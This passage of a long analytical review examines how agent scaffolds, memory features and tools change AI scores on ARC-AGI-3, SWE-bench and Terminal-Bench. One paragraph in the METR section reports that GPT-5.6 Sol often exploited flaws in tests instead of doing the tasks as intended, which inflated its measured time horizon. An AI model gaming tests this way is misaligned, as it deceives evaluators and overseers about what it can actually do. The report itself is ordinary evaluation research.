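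The ARC Prize competition uses hidden games, which are a better test of transfer. The first milestone prize of 2026 went to an entry from Tufa Labs called The Duck, in which a small open-source language model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) describes the approach as similar to the Duke scaffold. The Duck beat its competitors but may not have solved most of the games. Still, its win suggests that the approach helps on games beyond those on which the Duke team developed it.

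### The dispute over Arcgentica

On launch day, the company Symbolica announced a score of 36.08%, when every model on the official leaderboard was below 1%. Its scaffold, Arcgentica, ran on Opus 4.6. One copy of the model acts as a coordinator and takes no actions in the game. It hands work to other copies that explore, form theories, test them or carry out a solution, and which send back short summaries so that the coordinator doesn't fill its context window. They also share a database of hypotheses and findings.

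Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the agent completed 113 of 182 levels and seven of the 25 public games. Completing 62% of the levels earned only 36% of the points because the scoring squares the agent's efficiency and gives later levels more weight. The run cost $1,005. Symbolica compared its score and cost with those of Opus 4.6 alone, which scored 0.25% for $8,900.

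That comparison doesn't give the exact gain from the scaffold, because official scores come from the semi-private games, whereas Symbolica used the public ones. The 0.25% is the official score for Opus 4.6 that The Decoder also reported at launch, before ARC Prize's April paper listed 0.50%. The gap of about 36 points is so large that a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain most of it, especially if the public games are harder, as ARC Prize now believes. The scoring rules have also changed since, and Fox and colleagues put Symbolica's run at 39.0% under the newer ones.

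The argument that followed was mostly about whether the scaffold was general. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, lairv noted that the result didn't qualify for the official leaderboard, but that the scaffold, according to its developers, wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific though" and told readers to look at the prompts. Another commenter said the prompts encoded a great deal of knowledge about the tasks.

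A commenter called cxdorn, who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's software but not on the ARC agent, resolved part of the dispute by distinguishing the software kit, Agentica, from what was added to it for ARC-AGI-3. Agentica lets developers connect a model to any program and contains nothing about a particular application. Using it on ARC-AGI-3 required an interface through which the model could play the games and a prompt on how best to use that interface. According to cxdorn, the aim was to build a simple and efficient interface without telling the agent any solutions.

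So Symbolica could fairly call the kit general, and Chollet could fairly call the prompts specific. But the 36% came from the kit and the prompts together, so it can't show that the kit alone is general. Poetiq's defence of its ARC-AGI-2 solver had the same weakness. Chollet's "100%" is still too strong for the entire scaffold, because a coordinator, short summaries and a shared list of hypotheses would be just as usable in a software project or a search through medical records.

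Symbolica's scores for individual games give some evidence about the narrower charge that the developers fitted the scaffold to games they already knew. The developers had worked on the three preview games before the launch, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that their approach solved all three. If the scaffold had depended on knowledge of those games, it should have scored much higher on them than on the rest.

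| Games | Arcgentica's score |
|---|---|
| FT09 (preview) | 77.59% |
| VC33 (preview) | 17.14% |
| LS20 (preview) | 7.13% |
| Average of the three preview games | 34.0% |
| Average of the other 22 public games | 36.4% |

The scaffold did slightly worse on the three games its developers had practised on than on the other 22. Three games with such different scores can't show that familiarity didn't help, and the developers had at least a few hours with the other 22 before they published. But nothing in the scores suggests that the scaffold succeeded only on the games they had practised on. Symbolica also scored high on TR87 (69.21%) and low on BP35 (0.22%). Two quite different scaffolds showed the same contrast with the same model, which suggests that the split in ARC Prize's experiment had more to do with the games and Opus 4.6 than with what the Duke team had seen.

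None of this addresses Chollet's criticism, which was about the domain. All 25 games belong to ARC-AGI-3, so an agent with good advice on ARC-AGI-3 games could do equally well on old and new ones.

### How to tell whether a scaffold is specific

Calling a scaffold "specific" means little unless we say what it is specific to. A list of moves is specific to one game, while a tip about hidden time limits may help with many games but be useless for office work. The natural way to check how specific a scaffold is is to test it on tasks increasingly different from those its developers had seen.

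| Content of the scaffold | Games the developers saw | Hidden games of the same kind | Other kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded moves | Full marks | No help | No help |
| Advice on how ARC-AGI-3 games behave | Helps | Helps | Little or no help |
| Python and a searchable record of past actions | Helps | Helps | Helps where code and records are useful |

Most real scaffolds mix these, so it makes sense to judge each part separately. A description of the buttons shouldn't count against a scaffold, because no agent can play without knowing its possible moves, and ARC Prize told its human players the same thing. Advice on how the games behave is different, because the human players had to work that out for themselves. The Duke team's later prompt, for example, tells the model that a higher score means it has cleared a level, and that most games have a step limit or timer that resets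 the level when it runs out.

One practical way to identify the task-specific part of a scaffold is to see what developers rewrite when they move it to a new task. If they can change tasks without rewriting anything, the scaffold has no task-specific part. Fox and colleagues also used their scaffold on NetHack, an old and very long dungeon game. They kept the record of past actions and the coding tools, but replaced the ARC advice with reminders about hunger, prayer and shopkeepers.

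Reading a prompt shows what kind of help it contains, but not how much that help raises the score. Several lines of ARC advice might add 30 points or none, since a capable model may work out the same things within a few moves. Measuring the effect requires running the same games again with only the advice removed. Symbolica's announcement gives a score only for the complete scaffold, so both sides were arguing about how much the prompts mattered when nobody had measured their effect.

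A scaffold is harder to judge when every part is general but the developer chose the combination by trial and error on the benchmark. ARC Prize counts even a hand-picked choice of tools as a possible source of domain-specific overfitting, and this concern has a sound statistical basis. A developer who tries 100 combinations on three games and keeps the best will probably get an inflated score, because some combinations will do well on those games by chance. Testing on new games removes the part of the score that was luck, but not an advantage that is confined to games. Taken literally, though, ARC Prize's position would make even a Python interpreter suspect if somebody added it after looking at ARC games, although few tools are useful for more kinds of work.

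## Memory and coding tools on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet called Symbolica's prompts specific because they had been written for ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI raised its model's score on the same games without writing any advice about them. It changed only what the model could remember from one move to the next, using two features it had built for ordinary customers.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

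A language model has no record of earlier moves except what the scaffold sends with each request. On each move, a reasoning model first works out in private reasoning what the objects on the board do, then gives its move in a short visible reply. ARC Prize's official scaffold sent back the earlier boards, moves and visible replies but discarded the reasoning. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation.

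At one character per cell, this window holds at most 42 boards. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists human baselines that average 685 actions per public game. A model playing at that pace would have no record of the early levels for most of the game, and those levels introduce the rules that later levels combine.

Retained reasoning means that the scaffold sends the model's private reasoning back to it with the rest of the history. On move 20, the model can start from what it concluded on move 19 instead of working out the game again. In compaction, the model writes a summary when the conversation nears the length limit, and the scaffold replaces the old messages with it. The summary loses detail, but it can preserve a rule from the first level as long as later summaries repeat it.

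In the game LS20, for example, each yellow station refills the player's energy once and then disappears. The board shows which stations remain, but not that each works only once. A model that no longer has its earlier reasoning or the earlier boards has to rediscover this, and may run out of energy in the process.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with and without these features on the 25 public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% with both features, while producing about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI switched on both features together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

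OpenAI has an interest in this result. Its post recommends the company's own newer interface, which provides both features, and advises readers to rely on evaluations that use them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had also just set the official record of 30.2%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared that score with Sol's 38.3%. But Opus 5 had played the semi-private games, while Sol had played the public ones. Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games with the official scaffold, so it might not lead Opus 5 if both were tested on the same set. The comparison between Sol's own scores on the public games is much sounder because the model and the games stayed the same.

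### GPT-6 Astra under two conditions

ARC Prize now reports results under two official conditions. The Standard harness still discards private reasoning, but prompts the model to repeat in its visible replies anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses the model company's features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives scores under both conditions on the semi-private games.

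| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Every Provider Adapter run was also cheaper than every Standard run. The most expensive Adapter run cost about $23,500 and the cheapest Standard run about $26,100. At maximum effort with the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tests each setting only once, so the small differences within the Adapter column may be due to chance.

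In the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have worked things out in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. This is a guess, but it would fit the cost of the no-reasoning run, which was the highest of the twelve at $49,791.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the sceptical case from the same table. Astra scored 34 points more in the Adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning, and TNW concludes that "the scaffolding outperformed the reasoning dial outright". TNW also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which it had printed itself, because the first score comes from the Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%.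 OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the 99.9%.

TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. Astra needed the memory to reach 99.9%, but if the scaffold alone had produced that score, a weaker model with the same features should have come close. Sol had similar memory in OpenAI's July experiment, with retained reasoning and compaction, and reached only 38.3%. The two models played different sets of games, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of some 60 points.

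TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%, though it too needed the Provider Adapter. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. That is about eight points higher than the older model scored on that setup, but about 30 points lower than Astra scored when it could keep its reasoning.

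### When losing the past matters

An agent that forgets what a file says can open it again, but one that forgets a rule it inferred 200 moves earlier in a game may have nothing to reread. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this difference with short artificial episodes. The model saw a fact early in each episode and needed it much later to choose one of ten options. In some episodes, but not others, it could look the fact up again by using a step.

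With the full history, gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, answered correctly in all 400 episodes of this kind. Lencevicius then removed the old messages. The model still scored 100% when it could look up the fact, which it did, but only 7.5% when it couldn't, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, showed the same contrast, except that it declined to choose an option when it no longer had the fact. The useful finding is that removing the messages did not reduce accuracy when the fact was recoverable. The failures are unsurprising, since the test removes the only copy of the answer.

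Telling gpt-6-luna to carry forward anything important helped only a little, raising its score from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes still included the fact it needed in just 21.5% of episodes, although it used the fact whenever they did. Taking useful notes depends on recognising what will matter later, which is difficult early in an unfamiliar game.

Lencevicius also tried to identify which part of the Provider Adapter was responsible for its effect, by changing one part at a time for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games.

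| Memory given to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average score on four games |
|---|---|
| Invitation to take notes, oldest messages dropped (Standard) | 9.2% |
| Invitation to take notes, old messages summarised | 63.1% |
| Old messages summarised, no invitation | 36.3% |
| Old messages summarised, private reasoning retained (Provider Adapter) | 71.8% |

Summaries and notes together closed most of the gap without any private reasoning. If this holds more widely, much of the Adapter's advantage comes from a feature that anybody could add to any model. But the evidence is limited because each figure comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the game FT09 with the Standard harness scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius also picked games on which the Adapter was already known to help a lot.

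### PRO-LONG, Schema and Strands

Summaries discard information, so the model has to decide what to keep. PRO-LONG, the Duke team's successor to the scaffold that solved TR87, avoids this decision by keeping everything. After each action, it adds the move, the model's plan and the resulting board to a log file, which can grow to 320,000 lines. The model searches this log with code instead of reading all of it, as in the earlier scaffold.

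Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with an unusually demanding baseline, the same coding agent without the log. The baseline agent could still run code and keep its own notes in files. With a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. Across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, the log added 18 percentage points on average.

In further tests with GPT-5.5, the log helped little without good ways to search it. When the model could only read files, it scored 23.1%, no better than the agent that had no log but could run code. Text search raised this to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%. Wiping the model's own files after every call barely affected PRO-LONG's score, but lowered the score of the agent without a log by about four points.

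The log also helped much more on some games than on others. In M0R0, a maze where the player moves two blocks at once, the log raised the average from 34.2% to 100%. In SB26 and CD82, where the current board shows most of what a player needs, both agents did well. But Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 5% to 100% on SB26 when Lencevicius replaced truncation with summaries, so even a game that hardly needs a complete log may need some memory.

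Schema, the scaffold that Zeng and colleagues built, requires the model to do more. The model writes a program that predicts the next board from the current board and a proposed action. Schema replays the recorded history through the program and reports every wrong prediction so that the model can correct the program. The model can then use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves without taking real actions. When the model plays the sequence, Schema checks each result against the prediction and drops the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

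The first public release claimed 98.98%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that they used a second model to rerun games that had scored below 80%, and kept the better result. Their later paper reports each model's score separately. Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's standard coding agent, and 99.2% in Schema. Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% in Claude Code and 86.1% in Schema.

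The figures for Sol can be lined up with OpenAI's, because both teams ran it at maximum effort on the public games.

| Scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, reasoning discarded | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's standard coding agent | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

The size of each step is approximate because two teams ran the tests and may have used different limits on actions. But Codex, a general-purpose scaffold for writing software, added 49 points to Sol's official score, well over half of the total gain from Codex and Schema together. Its developers had not designed it for these games.

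The third scaffold has no comparable baseline. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with an open-source kit for building agents, and compares it with the model's official 30.16%. The difference of almost 70 points doesn't measure the scaffold's gain, because the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games, while Strands Agents mention 25 games, which is the size of the public set. ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games, but Sol did better on the public ones, so the difference could overstate or understate the gain.

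Training may also have helped Opus 5. Zeng and colleagues list its training cutoff as May 2026, two months after ARC Prize released the public games, so it could have learned from material about them. This is a smaller concern for Fable 5's PRO-LONG and Schema scores, because its cutoff was January. Strands Agents also don't say whether they kept the official limit on actions. A proper baseline would be Opus 5's score on the same 25 games, with the same limit and a minimal scaffold.

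Results on hidden games are lower but still substantial. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize's 2026 competition with 72.56%. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so they used much weaker models than Opus 5. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. In that entry, an open model ran inside Codex's software and kept confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices rather than any one component. One of those choices was to train the model further on records of the agent's own play, so the score reflects more than memory and code.

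### What the developers fitted to the games

The general parts of PRO-LONG are its log, text search and Python. Its prompt also contains hints about ARC-AGI-3 games, but Fox and colleagues gave the same hints to the agent without a log. The hints may have raised both scores, but they can't explain the 18-point difference. The argument over Symbolica's prompts lacked this kind of comparison.

Strands Agents describe their scaffold as the same minimal one developers use in ordinary products. The kit is general, but the code they published for the games is less general. It loads a set of tools named after PRO-LONG, keeps the same log as PRO-LONG, and clears the same file of planned actions before each call. They acknowledge that they built on PRO-LONG. Their score is therefore better evidence about the Duke team's design with a stronger model than about the kit alone.

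Schema's tools for checking programs and searching for plans would work in any setting with predictable rules. A separate adapter for each benchmark supplies the observations and available actions, and the ARC-AGI-3 version lets a plan start by resetting the level. The more important restriction is that replaying history tests a program well only if the same action in the same situation reliably has the same effect. Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the method to test how much it contributes. On the ten longest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full scaffold, 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of code, and 52.4% when a wrong prediction no longer stopped a plan.

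Both teams also ran their scaffolds outside ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues had an agent play the dungeon game NetHack five times in a row and measured its best progress. GPT-5.6 reached 24.5% on average with the log and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3 reached 11.3% and 5.1%. The log helped only modestly in the first attempt, before there were any past games to search. NetHack involves a lot of chance and looks nothing like a coloured-grid puzzle, so this is good evidence that the log is useful beyond ARC, although the team rewrote the advice in the prompt.

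Zeng and colleagues used DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic scaffold. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 and 18.0, so more reasoning by the model made up for most of what the basic scaffold lacked. On MazeBench, a large three-dimensional world containing 100 gems, Astra collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex in the same number of actions. These tests extend the evidence only to other kinds of games.

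### Which condition measures the model

ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models, because it gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It sees the Provider Adapter as a separate test of how well a model performs with the memory features designed for it.

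OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning. On this account, the Standard harness measures performance under a handicap that users never impose. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but the comparison with human players supports it. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to replicate the same procedure for people and machines. People who play the games remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect.

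The same reasoning counts against treating PRO-LONG scores as human-like performance. As ARC Prize points out, its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the scores measure the model and its tools together.

The Decoder reports that Chollet responded to OpenAI's July result by ruling out scaffolds that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every user of a company's interface. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

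Retained reasoning and compaction are clearly permitted, but PRO-LONG's prompt is not allowed. PRO-LONG's log is harder to classify because the Duke team developed it while working on these games. A Python interpreter that somebody adds after looking at the games raises the same difficulty.

Neither official condition provides a script, which matters for the dispute between Lao Mein and Greenblatt. The Adapter preserves what the model has already worked out, and nobody tells the model how a game works. Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% is therefore a large scaffold gain on narrow tasks, achieved without task-specific scaffolding. The original objection did not cover that combination.

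### What near-perfect scores leave open

The tasks are just as narrow when a model has general-purpose memory. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have a tightly limited format, fixed rules and definite goals. Scores are also so close to 100% that the games can't measure how much further a model's ability extends.

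In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, which he had long argued for. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also mentions users' complaints about failures elsewhere, but such complaints can't be used to estimate how common the failures are.

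Results in other games are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra, using Codex, found 23 gems in MazeBench, compared with a median of 29 for the 50 best human players, who spent an average of 37 hours on the game. In NetHack, the best of its five published attempts reached 20.6% on the progress scale, although the official scaffold showed it only the last 16 observations and gave it no tools. Better memory might raise that score. But NetHack has a fixed condition for winning, whereas somebody who writes a report or plans a budget often has to decide what a good result would be.

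## Software engineering with custom interfaces and with a plain shell

Fixing software is ordinary paid work, unlike playing coloured-grid games, but in both cases a program can check the result. Scaffolds for fixing software became simpler as models improved. In 2024, researchers wrote special commands and step-by-step pipelines. By 2025, a loop of about 100 lines that passes the model's commands to an ordinary shell was enough for high scores.

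### A SWE-bench task

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python packages. Each task starts with a real GitHub issue in which someone reports a bug or requests a feature. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It has to change the code so that the project's tests pass, including hidden tests for the issue, and it gets no partial credit if only some of them pass.

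Most studies use one of two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 self-contained tasks, mainly bug fixes. According to the SWE-bench site, SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people reviewed to make sure the descriptions were clear and the problems solvable.

### SWE-agent's custom commands

GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of early 2024, struggled with a plain Linux shell. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when an edit breaks the code. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) therefore introduced commands designed to suit the model.

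SWE-agent's search commands return at most 50 matches. If there are more, a message prompts the model to narrow its search. Opening a file shows 100 numbered lines at a time. To edit, the model gives a first line, a last line and the replacement text, and the scaffold shows the result immediately. A syntax checker inspects each edit. If the edit introduces certain errors, the scaffold discards it, shows the model what went wrong and lets it try again. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each, so that old material takes up less of the model's input.

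With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% when it had only the shell. Removing the edit command lowered the score to 10.3%, and showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. The model did worse with a search tool that stepped through matches one by one, as text editors for humans do, than with no special search tool (12.0% compared with 15.7%). It tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or space in its context window.

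The commands helped by compensating for GPT-4 Turbo's weaknesses at a kind of work the scaffold's developers understood well, so a model without those weaknesses would benefit less from them. None of the commands contains a hint about any particular bug.

### Agentless's fixed pipeline

SWE-agent let the model choose each step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) removed that choice in *Agentless* because they thought the models of the time were easily confused and rarely recovered from an early mistake. Their scaffold takes every issue through the same three stages.

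The scaffold begins by locating the code to change. It gives the model the issue and a list of the project's files, and the model picks the files most likely to need changes. A separate text-similarity search adds candidates, and the scaffold keeps three files. It then gives the model only the names of the classes and functions in those files. The model picks the relevant ones, reads their code and marks the places to edit. The scaffold repeats the marking step to get four sets of places.

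For the repair, the model writes ten possible changes for each set, or 40 in all. It also writes tests that should fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The scaffold keeps the changes that break the fewest of the project's existing tests and prefers those that also pass the new test. It then submits the winner of a vote among the remaining changes. The new tests were unreliable. Agentless produced a test that correctly failed on the original code for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed on the developers' actual fix.

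Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. In 2024 Agentless beat every open-source agent that chose its own steps. It is a script in Lao Mein's sense, since its developers decided in advance how to fix a bug and left the model only the individual steps.

### mini-SWE-agent's loop

The SWE-agent team later asked how much of this machinery newer models still needed. Their mini-SWE-agent keeps only the basic agent loop, which Gulati (2025) describes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*. The scaffold extracts each command from the model's reply and runs it in the shell, its only tool. It has no edit command, search tool or syntax checker. It also doesn't shorten the history, so a run stops if its history exceeds the model's input limit.

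SWE-bench now uses this scaffold to compare models, so that differences in score can't come from differences in scaffolding. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, Gemini 3 Pro reached 74% on SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold.

| Scaffold | Model and period | Tasks | Solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 (history) | Lite | 11.0% | $1.46 |
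| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 (history) | Lite | 18.0% | $1.67 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 (history) | Full set | 12.5% | $1.59 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o, 2024 (history) | Lite | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Verified | 82.0% | $2.42 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | 45 hardest in Verified | 82% | $0.39 |

The figures for Opus 4.7 come from the testing company Vals AI. The rows use different sets of tasks, and Yang and colleagues averaged costs only over the tasks their agents solved, so the table can't be used to rank the scaffolds. It does show that a model with only a shell now solves most of the tasks people rated hardest, whereas in 2024 a shell-only agent solved about one in nine of an easier set of tasks.

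### Whether the gap has shrunk

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scores from the plain loop with those that companies reported using their own scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in the plain loop and 63.7% in Anthropic's set-up, a gap of 11 points. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, released later in 2025, which scored 74.2% and 76.2%. But companies choose the conditions they report, and the trend wasn't uniform. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4, also a 2025 model, when it moved from SWE-agent to a scaffold from its maker, xAI.

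Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran a better-controlled test. They put seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full products for programmers, Claude Code and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Repetition matters because an agent's results can vary between identical runs. Among the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold typically changed the result on 13%. Swapping the scaffold also changed the result on 13%, while swapping the model changed it on 26%.

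No scaffold led consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Opus 5.5 scored above 93% on that set, so a better scaffold could have raised its score only slightly. The hard tasks left more room for improvement, but Claude Code still had no lead on them.

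The scaffolds differed more in cost than in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode without a detectable gain in tasks solved. But mini-SWE-agent's plain loop isn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens overall in it than in Claude Code because it took 141 steps instead of 104. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites another comparison, also of seven models, in which the scaffold changed cost far more than success.

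Smaller models still depend heavily on their scaffolds. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested all three designs described above with models that fit on a single graphics processor. The figures show how many of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks each pairing of model and scaffold solved.

| Scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
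| Agentless (reduced) | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |

Agentless now solves fewer tasks than the plain loop with every model, but the comparison is unfair to it because Zhao and colleagues had it write one change instead of 40 and left out its tests. With SWE-agent's commands, one model solves nine more tasks, another solves 35 fewer, and the third solves about the same number.

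*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of custom commands by giving models either ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files or only a shell, while keeping the rest of the scaffold fixed. Nemotron-3 30B, the weakest model, solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the tools and 10.2% without them. The much larger Nemotron-3 550B did better without them, solving 69.4% compared with 65.8%, and at less than half the cost, because it combined several operations in one command. Within this family, the tools helped the weaker model and hindered the stronger one, which fits the history well. But Mistral Medium 3.5, a capable model from another company, dropped from 68.6% to 45.4% without the tools. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens in a shell anyway, it scored almost seven points higher without them.

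Scaffolds can differ more in performance on harder tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, used 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a later and harder version of the benchmark.

| Scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PI, a lean scaffold | 60.3% | 30.2% |
| The model company's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 52.4% | 34.9% |
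| OpenHands | 49.2% | 57.1% |

Each task was run only once per score, so PI's three-task lead over Codex could be due to chance. The 27-point difference between PI and OpenHands for Opus 5 is too large to attribute to chance. Part of the reason may be that PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own limits. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found gaps of up to 18 points between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, and the best scaffold varied by model.

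Custom commands no longer give strong models much advantage over a plain shell on SWE-bench Verified. Scaffolds still differ widely in performance elsewhere, but more elaborate ones don't reliably perform better. Some groups have also customised scaffolds without hand-writing commands, by having a program tune them to Terminal-Bench automatically.

### METR's own scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

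METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Readers had suspected that METR underestimated models by using its own general scaffolds instead of products that companies had optimised for their own models.

METR (2026) measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. It also measured GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a general scaffold that generates several possible actions before each step and uses other calls to the model to rate them. To see how much chance mattered, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though the difference wasn't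 statistically significant.

The test may be slightly unfair to the products, which companies built for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also describes its versions of both products as unpolished. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation, since quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget barely changed its result.

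METR believes that a scaffold's prompts can also influence how often a model exploits flaws in the tests instead of doing the task as intended. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct in June 2026, the model did this more often than any other public model METR had tried in that scaffold. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

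### Specialisation in the model's training

A model that works with a simpler scaffold isn't necessarily more general. Companies now train models intensively to work as programming agents, so the models may have learned the procedures that SWE-agent and Agentless supplied. For example, when Fan and colleagues' weakest model had only a shell on Terminal-Bench, 66% of its runs ended after it tried to call tools that it had learned to use in training but no longer had.

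Whether training ties a model to one scaffold seems to depend partly on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate records of successful work. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared the two methods on data-science contests, in which an agent has to train a predictive model and submit its predictions.

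Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the open model Qwen3-30B on Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to 60 contests. They trained a second copy by reinforcement learning on 848 artificial contests, a method they call SandMLE. Each artificial contest had only 50 to 200 examples, which cut the time to run the agent's code from about 196 seconds to 14 and made thousands of practice attempts feasible. They then tested both copies on 62 other contests, using scaffolds the copies had not been trained in, and counted valid submissions.

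| Version of Qwen3-30B | Valid submissions in MLE-Agent | Valid submissions in AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned on Claude's solutions | 17.7% | 66.1% |
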